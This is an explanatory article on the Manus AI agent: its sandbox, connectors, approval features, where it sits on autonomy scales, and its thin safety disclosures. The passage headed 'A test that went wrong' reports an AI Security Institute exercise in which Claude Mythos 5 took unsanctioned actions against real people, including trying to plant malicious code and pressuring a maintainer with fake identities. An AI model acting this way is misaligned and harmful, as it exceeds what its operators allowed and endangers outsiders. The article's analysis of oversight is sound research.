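# Manus and the debate over the safety of highly autonomous AI agents

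## What Manus does and how much it does alone

Manus is a general-purpose AI agent that the start-up Butterfly Effect launched on 6 March 2025. An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools, with limited human input. A chatbot also runs on a language model, but it answers one message and then waits for the next. A chatbot can give advice on choosing between ten job applicants, while a user can give Manus the ten CVs, leave, and come back to a ranked spreadsheet. To produce it, the agent opens files, runs programs and makes many small decisions that nobody approves individually. Manus became a common example in arguments about AI safety because Butterfly Effect advertised its ability to work without a person watching.

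Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in China in 2022, and the company moved to Singapore in 2025. Its first product was Monica, a browser extension that ran on ChatGPT. Meta agreed to buy the company at the end of 2025, but Beijing ordered the deal cancelled, according to *Manus 2.0 and Cue give AI agents their own email* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September 2026, the company said on the Manus website that it was independent again.

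### One task from request to result

The CV job comes from the launch video, which Liu (2025) described at the time in *New Chinese AI Agent Manus Is Said to Beat OpenAI's Deep Research*. The team sent Manus a compressed file of ten CVs, and the agent reviewed them, ranked the candidates with an assessment of each, and produced an Excel file. Companies pick their own demonstrations, so the video doesn't show how often Manus gets such a job right, but the task is a convenient example for following how Manus works.

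Manus consists of several cooperating agents. According to Tizkova's *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers* (E2B is the firm that supplies the computers), a planner agent breaks the request into a sequence of subtasks, and executor agents carry them out. For the CVs, the subtasks might be to unpack the file, read each CV, settle on criteria, score the candidates, and build the spreadsheet. The user sees a to-do list, which Manus updates as it works. Manus has to choose the criteria unless the user has spelled them out, and that choice matters a great deal to the applicants.

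The executors work in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that limits what a program can reach. Each task gets its own sandbox, which is a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software in a data centre. Butterfly Effect wrote on the Manus blog in January 2026 that the machine has a network connection, a file system, a browser and other software, and that Manus can type commands into it and write and run its own programs. The ability to write programs explains much of the product's range. The company doesn't have to build a feature for ranking CVs, for example, if the agent can write a short script that reads the files and fills in the table.

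Manus has root access (full administrator rights) inside the sandbox, so it can change system files or even wipe the disk. Butterfly Effect defends this on the grounds that the damage stays inside one disposable machine, which Manus replaces if an error can't be repaired. An idle sandbox goes to sleep, and the company may recycle it after 7 days for free users or 21 days for Pro subscribers. If the user reopens the task after that, Manus restores the uploads and finished results but not the intermediate code. A manager who wants to know a month later how the agent ranked the candidates may therefore find the spreadsheet but not the script that produced it.

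The sandbox also protects only the machine. Much of what people want from an agent involves things outside the sandbox, so Manus uses connectors, which let it read or act in a user's other accounts, such as email or file storage. In one example on the Manus blog, a user who is out without a laptop needs a contract from a computer at home. Manus finds the file there and emails it to the client through the user's Gmail account. If it sends the wrong contract, starting a new sandbox does not undo the email.

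At launch, Manus ran on several models from other companies. These included Anthropic's Claude, according to Innovators Under 35's *Yichao “Peak” Ji* (2025), a profile of Butterfly Effect's chief scientist, and versions of Alibaba's Qwen that Butterfly Effect had fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes. Butterfly Effect built the system around the models: the planning, the tools, the sandbox, and the points at which a person can get involved.

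### What the user can see and stop

Users can watch much of what Manus does. The to-do list updates live, the browser session is visible while Manus searches, and a menu entry opens all the files the task has produced. Users can also give new instructions during a task. One outside developer told Liu that Manus behaved like a proactive intern and accepted extra tasks while it was already working. But Manus does not depend on users watching or intervening. According to Innovators Under 35, its selling point was that people could close their laptops and come back to completed work.

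Manus had no formal review step until July 2026, sixteen months after its launch. In Plan Mode, which Butterfly Effect presented in *Introducing Plan Mode*, the agent asks about anything unclear and then writes out its goals, steps and constraints. The user can edit any part of the plan, and Manus does not start until the user confirms or dismisses it. If the user turns on Plan Mode during a task, Manus stops, plans the next phase and waits.

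Plan Mode is off unless the user turns it on. The company justifies it mostly as a way to avoid wasted effort, such as building a website with the wrong layout or no way to pay. It still gives the user real but coarse control, since a single click on "Confirm" can approve an hour of separate actions.

When Manus works on the user's own computer, a feature that dates from March 2026, it must get the user's explicit approval before it runs a terminal command (a typed instruction to the operating system), Pulse 2.0's *Manus* reported. The user can approve commands one at a time or let trusted ones run automatically. Scheduled tasks, which run at set times, have a setting on the Manus edit screen for skipping confirmations altogether. Busy people probably choose the options that require fewer approvals, but only Butterfly Effect has the usage figures.

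Releasebot's *Manus Release Notes* (2026) reproduces an employee's account of using Manus to make a launch film in September 2026. Manus read the company's meeting notes, Slack messages and code, and after 76 minutes it proposed three directions. The employee replied with a letter and two words, and a few hours of polishing followed. The employee estimates that Manus usually gets a first version of a video 80 to 90 percent of the way, and that the remainder is often what people care about most. Manus worked largely without supervision, but a person still made the main choice and finished the job.

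### The launch claims

In the March 2025 launch video, Yichao Ji, co-founder and chief scientist of Butterfly Effect, called Manus "a truly autonomous agent that bridges the gap between conception and execution". Fortune (2025) contrasted this claim with rival agents that still needed human guidance. About 2 million people joined the waiting list within a week.

The evidence that came with the claim was a set of scores on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. GAIA consists of questions that call for web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each has one correct answer, and an agent scores only if it matches that answer exactly, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page. Info-Tech Research Group's *Assessing Manus* gives the definitions of the three levels. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than five steps, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten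 steps and a combination of tools, and Level 3 questions can require action sequences of any length. Johnivan (2025), in *Is the New Manus AI Agent Better Than OpenAI’s?*, reported these results:

| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI Deep Research | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.5% | 74.3% | 67.9% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% | 67.4% |
| 3 | 57.7% | 47.6% | 42.3% |

The Manus team did not test its agent directly against OpenAI's, although Johnivan also wrote that it had. According to a footnote on the Manus launch page, the comparison figures came from OpenAI's release blog. In the company's favour, the same footnote states that it tested Manus in the configuration that customers used. Still, the scores are the company's own, the lead at Level 2 is a single point, and Fortune noted that Butterfly Effect had published no technical paper that would let others check the work.

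Even if Manus's GAIA scores are accurate, they show only that it was good at finding answers to hard questions, which is a narrower claim than "truly autonomous". GAIA doesn't measure whether an agent asks before taking an irreversible step. Manus also got more than four in ten of the hardest questions wrong, so somebody ought to check its work.

Ji did not call Manus "fully autonomous" in the video; the phrase spread through press reports, some of them overexcited. One article, reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, asked what happens when AI "stops asking for permission". Amazon's cloud division, which supplies computing to Manus, also used the phrase. In a December 2025 press release, it announced that Manus had launched "the world's first fully autonomous AI agent" and credited the agent with "independent thinking" (AWS, 2025). The wording matters because some researchers reserve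 "fully autonomous" for the top level of a scale of agent autonomy. Butterfly Effect itself made a similar but weaker claim that month, when it promised complex work with "significantly less supervision" in its Manus 1.6 release.

### What happened when people tried it

Manus ran less smoothly in early use than in the video. Fortune reported crashes and errors during the first week, when access was by invitation only.

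A writer for the United Nations University (UNU) later asked Manus for a critical analysis of Llama 4, a family of language models that Meta had just released. The writer's questions included whether Meta's evaluation results were trustworthy and why one of the models existed only in a blog post. Manus opened a browser within seconds and worked through research papers, developer forums, blogs and news articles while its to-do list changed on the screen. The writer went for coffee, and a detailed report was ready after about fifteen minutes. Manus was weakest at checking sources, and a reader who sees only the finished report may not be able to tell whether it was carefully sourced.

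None of this amounted to harm. The only public register that listed Manus at the time was a monitor of AI incidents in the news, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its entry of 10 March 2025, *Chinese Autonomous AI 'Manus' Sparks Future Risk Questions*, classes Manus as a hazard, meaning that harm was plausible but had not occurred. The entry lists concerns about job losses, costly mistakes and who would be responsible for those mistakes.

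The entry is weak evidence even of a hazard. An AI system wrote the text from half a dozen press articles, most of them Turkish, and the OECD warns readers not to report it as the organisation's view. The first reason given for the classification is that the articles describe Manus as fully autonomous. So a press description became a basis for the hazard entry without anyone testing the product in between.

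### How much of a real job it could finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) provided a much better measure. It tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as the professional freelancer's. Manus ranked first among the agents tested, meeting that standard on 2.5% of projects.

That figure is far below the 86.5% on the easiest GAIA questions, but the two tests measure different things. A GAIA question requires a short answer, while a freelance project requires work a client would accept, and one bad flaw can make it unacceptable. In 2025, the practical case for supervising Manus therefore hardly needed a theory of AI risk, because the best agent in the test nearly always failed when left to complete a whole professional job alone.

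That argument weakens as the underlying models improve. Butterfly Effect rents its models and says it picks the best one for each part of a task, so the 2.5% figure, which dates from 2025, probably understates what Manus can do now. An agent that often succeeds is also harder to supervise than one that almost never does, because its user has more reason to stop checking its work.

### Manus 2.0

Butterfly Effect released Manus 2.0 on 28 September 2026. The important change for autonomy is in how tasks start. Scheduled tasks could start only at a time the user had set, but the new Automations can also start a task when something happens in a connected service, such as a new email, a Slack message or a calendar event. The user describes once what to watch for and what to do, and after that someone else's message can start Manus working while the user is asleep. Plan Mode is little help then,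 because a person has to be there to switch it on.

Manus can also work for longer on a Cloud Computer. Manus' *What is the Cloud Computer?* describes it as a dedicated machine that runs programs around the clock, whereas an ordinary sandbox is temporary. The company introduced it in the spring, and in Manus 2.0 it recommends one for running an automation permanently.

Manus now has its own visible workspace on the user's computer, where it can use the files, browser and apps the user has approved. The user can watch it work live from a phone. But a user who approves an email program does so before knowing which emails the agent will try to send.

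Cue, a separate app that came out on the same day, gives its agents the most autonomy. Each agent has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. Several agents can share a group chat and pass work to one another. In Butterfly Effect's example, one agent researches venues for a launch in New York, another makes a shortlist and a third drafts the presentation, while the user sets the direction and makes the final decision. The agents can also spend money, up to a budget the user sets. The company's announcement does not mention separate approval for each payment.

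## The case against fully autonomous agents, applied to Manus

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (February 2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues argued against building the most autonomous kind of AI agent. All four work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Their paper came out a month before Manus and doesn't mention it.

The same four people linked their argument to Manus in a shorter article for MIT Technology Review, *Why handing over total control to AI agents would be a huge mistake*, published on 24 March 2025. In one sentence, they name Manus as a prominent example of an agent, alongside a feature that lets Anthropic's Claude operate a computer. They describe such systems as designed to work "without direct human oversight". They don't place Manus on their scale of autonomy or report having tried it.

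Grace Huckins used Manus as an example again in the same magazine in June 2025, but the article's warnings concern agents in general. Iason Gabriel, who works on AI ethics at Google DeepMind, said that agents' ability to do a range of tasks makes them useful but also involves giving away control. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, compared the current path of building agents to playing Russian roulette with humanity.

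### Who controls what

Mitchell and colleagues sort agents by how much of a program's behaviour a person has fixed in advance. Their scale has five levels:

| Level | What the model does | What people control | What the system controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that doesn't affect the program's course | Everything | Nothing |
| Router | Chooses between set paths | How each function works | When it runs |
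| Tool call | Chooses a tool and its inputs | What gets done | How |
| Multi-step agent | Decides on the next step and whether to continue | Which functions exist | Which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes and runs new code | Nothing | Everything |

The ten CVs from the Manus launch video can illustrate the scale of autonomy. A simple processor would summarise a CV, and a person would decide what to do with the summary. A router might send CVs and cover letters down separate code paths that a developer wrote. At the tool-call level, the developer has programmed a search for each applicant's former employer, and the model fills in the search terms. A multi-step agent chooses which of the developer's functions to run and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent can write and run a scoring script that no developer planned for.

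### Fourteen values

To work out what changes along the scale, the authors collected statements about agents from marketing material, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They drew 14 values from these, and judged how each one fares as autonomy rises. An *inherent* risk comes from the underlying model and exists at every level. An *amplified* risk is an existing weakness that autonomy makes worse. In a *countervailing* relationship, more autonomy brings both more benefit and more risk. Some values fit two of these patterns:

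| Pattern | Values |
|---|---|
| Amplified | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Inherent and amplified | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Countervailing | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Inherent and countervailing | Equity, sustainability |

For nine of the 14 values, then, the authors see risk growing with autonomy and no matching growth in benefit. These ratings are judgements that aren't based on counts of how often agents at each level did damage, and some have little support. For example, the authors mark humanlikeness as a growing risk but explain only why it is a risk at every level.

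The argument is more convincing where it explains how harm would happen. A chatbot's mistake stays in the conversation unless somebody acts on it, while a multi-step agent may base its next steps on the mistake. People are also more likely to trust a system when it is wrong if it is right most of the time. An agent linked to a bank account to make shopping easier could also drain the account.

The case against fully autonomous agents rests mainly on safety. Steps that are harmless one by one can combine into something harmful, and it may be unclear whether an agent will find a way around a guardrail. An agent that works through the same screens as its user can also delete files, impersonate the user or spend money from a stored credit card without setting off any warning, because its actions look like the user's own.

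Security is the clearest reason to treat the top level differently. At the first four levels, developers control the code that the agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. At the top level, the agent writes its own code and can open a breach that its developers didn't foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm from 1980, when computer systems wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. This is a good argument for human checks on decisions that could start a nuclear war, but a much weaker one for checks on most of what people ask Manus to do, which is closer to working on a spreadsheet.

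"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" concludes that risk rises as people cede control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. It recommends that developers and users adopt clear levels of autonomy, and that engineers and policymakers create dependable ways for people to override agents and set limits on them. It also calls for researchers to find methods to verify that an agent stays within those limits and can't override them.

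### Whether Manus is fully autonomous

By the table, it is. Manus writes programs and runs them, and the highest level requires nothing else.

The other definitions are narrower. The paper's introduction defines a fully autonomous agent as one that writes and executes its own code "beyond predefined constraints", and the MIT Technology Review article defines it as one that does so "without human constraints or oversight". Manus normally runs its code in a sandbox, and its user can watch and interrupt. It therefore doesn't meet the article's definition, at least when somebody is watching. Whether it meets the introduction's definition depends on whether a sandbox counts as a predefined constraint.

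Mitchell discussed Manus in a May 2025 podcast interview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Coming Age of Agentic AI* (2025). She said Manus "sort of said it was fully autonomous", which seemed to mean that it could write and execute its own code, and added that it works inside a secure environment. Mitchell sees full autonomy as a spectrum. An agent can write and run code with or without a sandbox, and she considers running it without one the riskiest case because no human constraint is left. Her view implies that Manus is fully autonomous, but not in the most dangerous form.

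Mitchell did not think a sandbox solves the problem, though. Language models sometimes call functions that don't exist in a software package. Attackers have begun to create those functions, she said, which gives them a way to influence an agent even inside its secure environment. Manus uses E2B, one of the two sandbox products she named as the state of the art.

Connectors are a simpler gap, because they give Manus access to accounts outside the sandbox. The agent is fairly constrained when a user uploads ten CVs and connects no accounts, but connecting Gmail and letting incoming messages start tasks overnight removes much of that constraint. "Fully autonomous" therefore describes some ways of using Manus better than it describes Manus as a whole.

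Researchers still disagree about whether fully autonomous agents exist, mostly because they define the term differently. *Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey, states that such agents "are not yet in operation", nine months after Amazon's cloud division announced that Manus was the first. By the definition in the Hugging Face table, they are now common. A buyer therefore learns very little from the phrase "fully autonomous" on its own.

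### A scale based on the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, avoid part of this problem by looking at the user instead of the code. For them, autonomy is the extent to which developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name each level after the role left to the user, and they give examples based on public releases and demonstrations up to June 2025:

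| Level | User's role | What the user does | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | Gemini Deep Research |
| 4 | Approver | Removes obstacles and approves consequential actions | Manus, Devin |
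| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs and can only switch the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

In the paper's example, the same imaginary agent gets the same request at every level, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Its model and tools never change. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and might do the data analysis themselves. At level 3, the agent asks the user which areas of research to explore further. At level 4, it shows its plan only for information and interrupts the user when it needs something like a password. At level 5, it delivers the finished report without having given the user any way to influence it.

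Feng and colleagues place Manus at level 4, one step below the top. They don't explain their placement of individual products, but Manus can't be at level 5 because its users can send new instructions in the middle of a task, and a level 5 agent gives users no way to take part.

The two scales can rate the same product differently because they measure different things. The Hugging Face scale, by Mitchell and colleagues, measures what a system can do without a developer having programmed it. Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which is an agent's capacity to act and depends partly on its tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that can write any program but must get permission before running each one is at the highest level of the Hugging Face scale and near the lowest level of Feng and colleagues'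 scale.

Manus's level on the role-based scale depends heavily on its settings. With Plan Mode on, a user can rewrite the plan before work begins, which resembles level 2 or 3. A scheduled task with confirmations switched off comes close to level 5, even though the user could still step in. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level at which an agent will operate, and the developer would have to renew the certificate when the agent's tools or environment changed. Manus would need frequent renewals because it often gains connectors and new ways to start tasks.

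Their proposed test of autonomy fits their definition less well, because it measures an agent's competence as well as its design. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it fails, a person helps more in each round until it succeeds. Manus failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so it would have been rated well below level 5 on that kind of work, however little its makers wanted users to intervene.

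*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nonetheless adopts the scale's five roles in its method for classifying organisations' internally built agents by risk, and calls for stricter governance at the higher roles.

### Objections and a limited defence

The top level of the Hugging Face table almost certainly covers far more than the paper was meant to forbid. It includes an ordinary coding agent that writes a script and runs it to see whether it works, so the paper's title, taken literally, would rule out one of the most common uses of AI agents. One reply is that the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" excludes a coding agent in a well-built sandbox. That reply works, but it also excludes many commercial agents, perhaps including Manus. The paper's claim that risk grows with each piece of control a user gives up applies most securely to Manus, because it doesn't depend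 on where the top level begins.

A second difficulty is that "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" finds "no clear benefit" in fully autonomous agents. Its own analysis has benefits growing with autonomy for five of the 14 values, and an appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes as a benefit at the top level. The two positions are compatible if the paper means that the last step up the scale adds nothing worth its risk. Its authors make a similar argument in MIT Technology Review, that people can have the benefits without surrendering complete control. But they don't compare a multi-step agent with a fully autonomous one on the same work, which they would need to do to support the claim.

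Hugging Face, the authors' employer, also has an interest in the outcome. It develops smolagents, an open-source framework for building agents, which the article recommends as one way to reduce the risks, in contrast to opaque proprietary systems. Manus is proprietary. The article discloses where its authors work, and its argument about control doesn't depend on anyone choosing Hugging Face's software. The argument also applies to smolagents. Mitchell and colleagues adapted their five levels from the blog post that introduced the framework, and its main type of agent acts by writing and running code, which puts it at the highest level, alongside Manus. Open code lets outsiders check what controls exist, but it doesn't stop an agent from sending the wrong email.

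Feng and colleagues offer a limited defence of full autonomy. They accept that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, since small errors can compound when nobody intervenes, but they describe two exceptions. If the material is too complex for the user to follow, the user's corrections may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided. And if the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, its mistakes can't affect the outside world. Voyager, one of their level 5 examples, plays the video game Minecraft, where a bad decision does little harm. The second exception doesn't cover Manus, because its sandbox is connected to the internet. The first might apply to some tasks, but nobody has published a test of whether users make Manus's results worse.

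Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence too. They are responding to a more ambitious defence, that such a system would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden also oppose fully autonomous AI. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* presents 12 arguments, answers six counterarguments, and refuses to set a date after which full autonomy might become acceptable. Their concerns include AI systems sidestepping human control, models picking up bias and deception from human data, and a threat to humanity's existence. They use a three-level scale from 1990. Systems at the first level achieve objectives that someone has set, those at the second adapt to changes in their environment, and those at the third develop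 their own objectives. They consider a system fully autonomous only if it is at the third level and lacks responsible human oversight.

Manus doesn't fit that description. It may choose the criteria for ranking job applicants, but the user asked for the ranking. The Luleå paper therefore supports the general case for oversight but applies less to products like Manus than its title suggests.

### A test that went wrong

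An agent can do something its operators never wanted without having objectives of its own. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

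Manus played no part in this, and the test conditions were unusual. The testers had switched off safeguards against cyber misuse, and some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The incident can't show how often a commercial agent would behave this way, but it supports Mitchell and colleagues' argument about the limits of sandboxes. Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task, and it reached real people through internet access that the testers had deliberately allowed, without breaking out of its sandbox.

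## What Butterfly Effect has published about safety, and who is accountable

AISI's incident report describes what an agent did in a test and under what conditions. Developers can publish similar information about their own products, usually in a safety framework or a system card. A safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do about them. A system card reports how a developer tested a particular AI system and what the tests found. A framework mostly describes intentions, so a company can have an excellent one and still publish no test results for the agent a customer is about to connect to their email.

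*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public. It has 45 fields for each agent, eight of them on safety, based on public material and correspondence with the developers up to 31 December 2025. Manus has an entry in only one of the eight safety fields, tying for last place with the agent from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the only one with entries in all eight.

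### The eight safety fields

The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry gives an idea of what a full set contains:

| Safety field | Entry for Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Guardrails | Read-only by default; asks before it edits files or runs commands |
| Sandboxing | Limits on the files and network connections that commands can reach |
| Risks evaluated | Misuse of agents, in the system card for the model Claude Opus 4.5 |
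| Internal safety results | In the same system card |
| Outside testing | A benchmark of attacks on agents from the security company Gray Swan, in the same system card |
| Capability benchmarks | In the same system card |
| Reporting of vulnerabilities | Anthropic has a programme |
| Known incidents | A cyber-espionage campaign that used AI |

The paper also lists Manus as one of eight agents with known incidents or reported security concerns. Manus had information in only one safety field, so it was almost certainly the field covering these incidents and concerns. Such reports came from security researchers or affected parties, so Butterfly Effect's own publications probably added nothing to the score.

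The score looks slightly harsh, because Butterfly Effect had put its GAIA results on the Manus launch page and capability benchmarks are one of the eight fields. The researchers may have left GAIA out because they were counting only coding and computer-use benchmarks. They also listed stop buttons and live views of an agent's work under autonomy and control, not safety, so Manus got no safety credit for its to-do list or visible browser session.

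Other material came too late to be included. Butterfly Effect explained its sandbox in detail in January 2026, and approval for terminal commands dates from March. If all of this were included, Manus might have information in four fields: guardrails, sandboxing, benchmarks and incidents. A buyer could then learn what Manus can do, what limits it and what has gone wrong, but not which risks the company had tested for or how often the agent had failed.

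Most developers left large gaps too:

| Group | Agents | Empty safety fields | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat agents | 12 | 42 of 96 | 3.5 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 | 4.8 |
| Enterprise agents | 13 | 69 of 104 | 5.3 |
| All agents | 30 | 135 of 240 | 4.5 |
| Manus alone | 1 | 7 of 8 | 7 |

Manus, which Staufer and colleagues class as a chat agent, had twice as many empty fields as the average for that group. Excluding Manus and Moonshot's agent lowers the average to 2.8 across the remaining ten. Butterfly Effect therefore published unusually little about safety, even for an industry that discloses little.

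The exact counts deserve some caution because the Index's press release and paper disagree. The press release, University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 empty fields out of 1,350 and five agents with known incidents, while the paper gives 227 and eight. A difference of one field between two agents may mean nothing, but the difference between Manus and the average chat agent is harder to dismiss.

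The comparison with Claude Code is less fair than it looks. Half of Claude Code's entries rely on the system card for Opus 4.5, a report on a model. The researchers excluded tests of a model alone unless the developer had put them in the context of the agent, and the card's section on misuse of agents presumably met that condition. Anthropic makes both the model and the agent, so one document can cover a good deal of both. Manus also ran on Claude at launch, but readers would have had to work out how much of Anthropic's testing still applied to the system Butterfly Effect had built around the model.

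### Missing documents and missing safeguards

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" where they could find no public information, and "None" where they had confirmed that something didn't exist. A "None found" entry therefore doesn't prove that Butterfly Effect had no safeguard or had run no test. The researchers read documents and, where they could, opened accounts to look at the products, but they didn't test any of the agents. The Index therefore ranks Manus low on disclosure without measuring how safely it behaves.

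The researchers wrote to the companies on 12 December 2025 and gave them until 11 January 2026 to correct their entries. Only 23% responded, and the developers of just four agents sent substantive comments. The correspondence is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Butterfly Effect replied. The request came at a busy time for the company, as news of its purchase by Meta came out in the same weeks.

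Ten of the 30 agents had no documented safety framework, so the lack of one would not make Manus unusual. Agents from companies incorporated in China did worst on this measure, with only one of five having a documented framework. Manus is not in that group because the Index lists it under the Cayman Islands.

Good disclosure doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Claude Code has a full set of safety information, including a record of serious misuse. Disclosure is still valuable because it gives customers something to check. If a company publishes no results, customers can't tell whether it tested its agent carefully or not at all.

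Joining Meta could have brought Manus under a larger company's safety rules, but public statements at the time suggested that Manus would keep operating as before. Fortune (2025) quoted Xiao Hong saying in December that the company would build on a stronger foundation "without changing how Manus works or how decisions are made". Manus was also to keep selling subscriptions through its own app and website. According to the investor research site Sacra, Meta had finished separating its operations from Manus's by 11 June 2026. Any safety review that depended on Meta's staff or systems would almost certainly have ended by then, more than three months before Manus 2.0 came out.

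### Why a security certificate is not a safety evaluation

Security certificates are more common than safety frameworks for agents, according to the home page of the AI Agent Index. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard. Two common standards are SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects the data it handles, and ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security.

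An auditor might check who can open the customer database, whether employees lose access when they leave, and how the company responds to a break-in. These checks matter for any service that stores people's CVs and contracts, but a company can pass them all and still sell an agent that emails the wrong contract to a client. If the user had given the agent permission to open the file and send email, the error would come from the agent's bad decision, not from an intruder or a failed access control.

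ISO/IEC 42001, which appears in the Claude Code entry, is more relevant to agent safety because it covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A well-run organisation probably catches more problems, but a certificate doesn't show how often a particular agent takes a harmful step.

Staufer and colleagues describe a similar gap at HubSpot, a maker of business software. Its Breeze agents have security certificates, and an outside firm carried out a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. The researchers found no published method or results for the test, so customers could not judge how thorough it was or what the firm had found.

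### Can Butterfly Effect rely on its suppliers' tests?

A company that rents its models has a reasonable case for leaving much of the safety work to the suppliers. Anthropic trains Claude to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, which benefits every product built on Claude to some extent. Almost all the agents in the Index use models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer and colleagues accept that this could simplify evaluation, since evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. It would be wasteful for every start-up to repeat the same tests. Butterfly Effect had about 120 employees when it moved its headquarters in June 2025, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

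Staufer says in the Cambridge press release that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model. An agent's planning, tools, memory and policies also shape behaviour that matters for safety, and very few developers publish tests of those.

This could apply to Manus because one of its executor agents may get a subtask that looks harmless without the rest of the request, and a connector lets it act on the result. The maker's policies, such as when the agent must ask for approval, determine whether a person gets a chance to catch the mistake.

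Butterfly Effect fine-tuned the Qwen models it used at launch, which can change how they respond, so the supplier's test results may no longer describe them accurately. Fortune noted at the time that it was unclear how much of Manus was the company's own work and how much came from the underlying models. Butterfly Effect also uses different models for different parts of a task, a combination that no single supplier is likely to have tested. According to Future AGI's *Manus AI Benchmark Results, Pricing and Best Alternatives in 2026*, an option called Manus Flex now lets customers use their own model key to run the agent on a model they pay for directly.

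Staufer and colleagues didn't measure how much risk comes from the model and how much from everything around it, so they can't say how far a supplier's tests fall short. But the AISI exercise supports their general point, because a test of Claude Mythos 5 without internet access would have missed its actions against real people.

A useful test of Manus would therefore run the whole agent with its connectors switched on. It would cover both cautious settings and riskier ones, including a scheduled task that skips confirmations, and count how often the agent did something irreversible that the user hadn't asked for. The developer would need to repeat at least part of the test after a release as large as Manus 2.0.

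OpenAI has published something similar for ChatGPT Agent, whose system card covers attempts to get around its safeguards, false statements and cyber capabilities, among other risks. OpenAI had the advantage of controlling both the model and the product. Butterfly Effect would find such a test harder, but it could probably afford one, since Manus announced in December 2025 that it had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue.

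### Who could have prevented a mistake

Suppose a manager connects Gmail to Manus and asks it to rank ten job applicants and email each of them feedback. Two applicants have the same surname, and Manus sends one of them the other's assessment, which includes a frank remark about a gap in employment.

The mistake begins when the model confuses the two people. The model's supplier could have trained it to make fewer such errors, but the supplier didn't decide to connect it to this mailbox.

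Butterfly Effect chose the model, built the connector, and decided what the agent must check before it sends anything. It could have had Manus compare the name in each assessment with the recipient's address, or show the manager all ten emails before sending them.

The manager chose to use Manus for a sensitive job and could have asked to see drafts, since ten short emails are not much work to read. But the manager can't inspect the model or Butterfly Effect's code, and the company sold Manus as a product that people could leave to work by itself.

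Each of the three can say that another is responsible. Staufer and colleagues argue that when several companies contribute to an agent, responsibility can become so spread out that "no single entity bears clear responsibility". If a business sets up an agent on HubSpot's platform, they consider it a joint product, because HubSpot can't foresee every use and the business can't see how the model works.

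Responsibility can be shared unequally. In this example, most of it should probably fall on Butterfly Effect, because it controlled the steps between the model's error and the sent email and could easily have fixed the problem by adding a preview. The manager would deserve more of the blame if they had switched off a clear warning or used Manus Flex to run the agent on an unreliable model. If the supplier had changed the model without notice and errors had risen sharply, Butterfly Effect would have a fair complaint against the supplier.

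The April 2025 version of Manus' *Platform Service Terms* combines the terms, the privacy policy and any order form into a single binding agreement between the user and Manus. Manus can update the terms, including any limits on its liability, without asking users to sign again, because a user who continues to use the service accepts the new version.

A liability clause in such a contract can settle whether the manager or Manus bears a loss. It generally can't remove the rights of the applicant, who never agreed to it. The model supplier isn't a party to the agreement either, so Butterfly Effect would have to rely on its own contract with the supplier to recover any money.

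The applicant would also need to work out which company to pursue. According to UTS, a Cayman Islands holding company and a Singapore operating company, Butterfly Effect Pte, had replaced a structure centred on Beijing by mid-2025. A complaint about the service would probably go to the Singapore company, but the applicant would be more likely to start with the employer, whose name is on the email.

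## User data, security and the reversed sale to Meta

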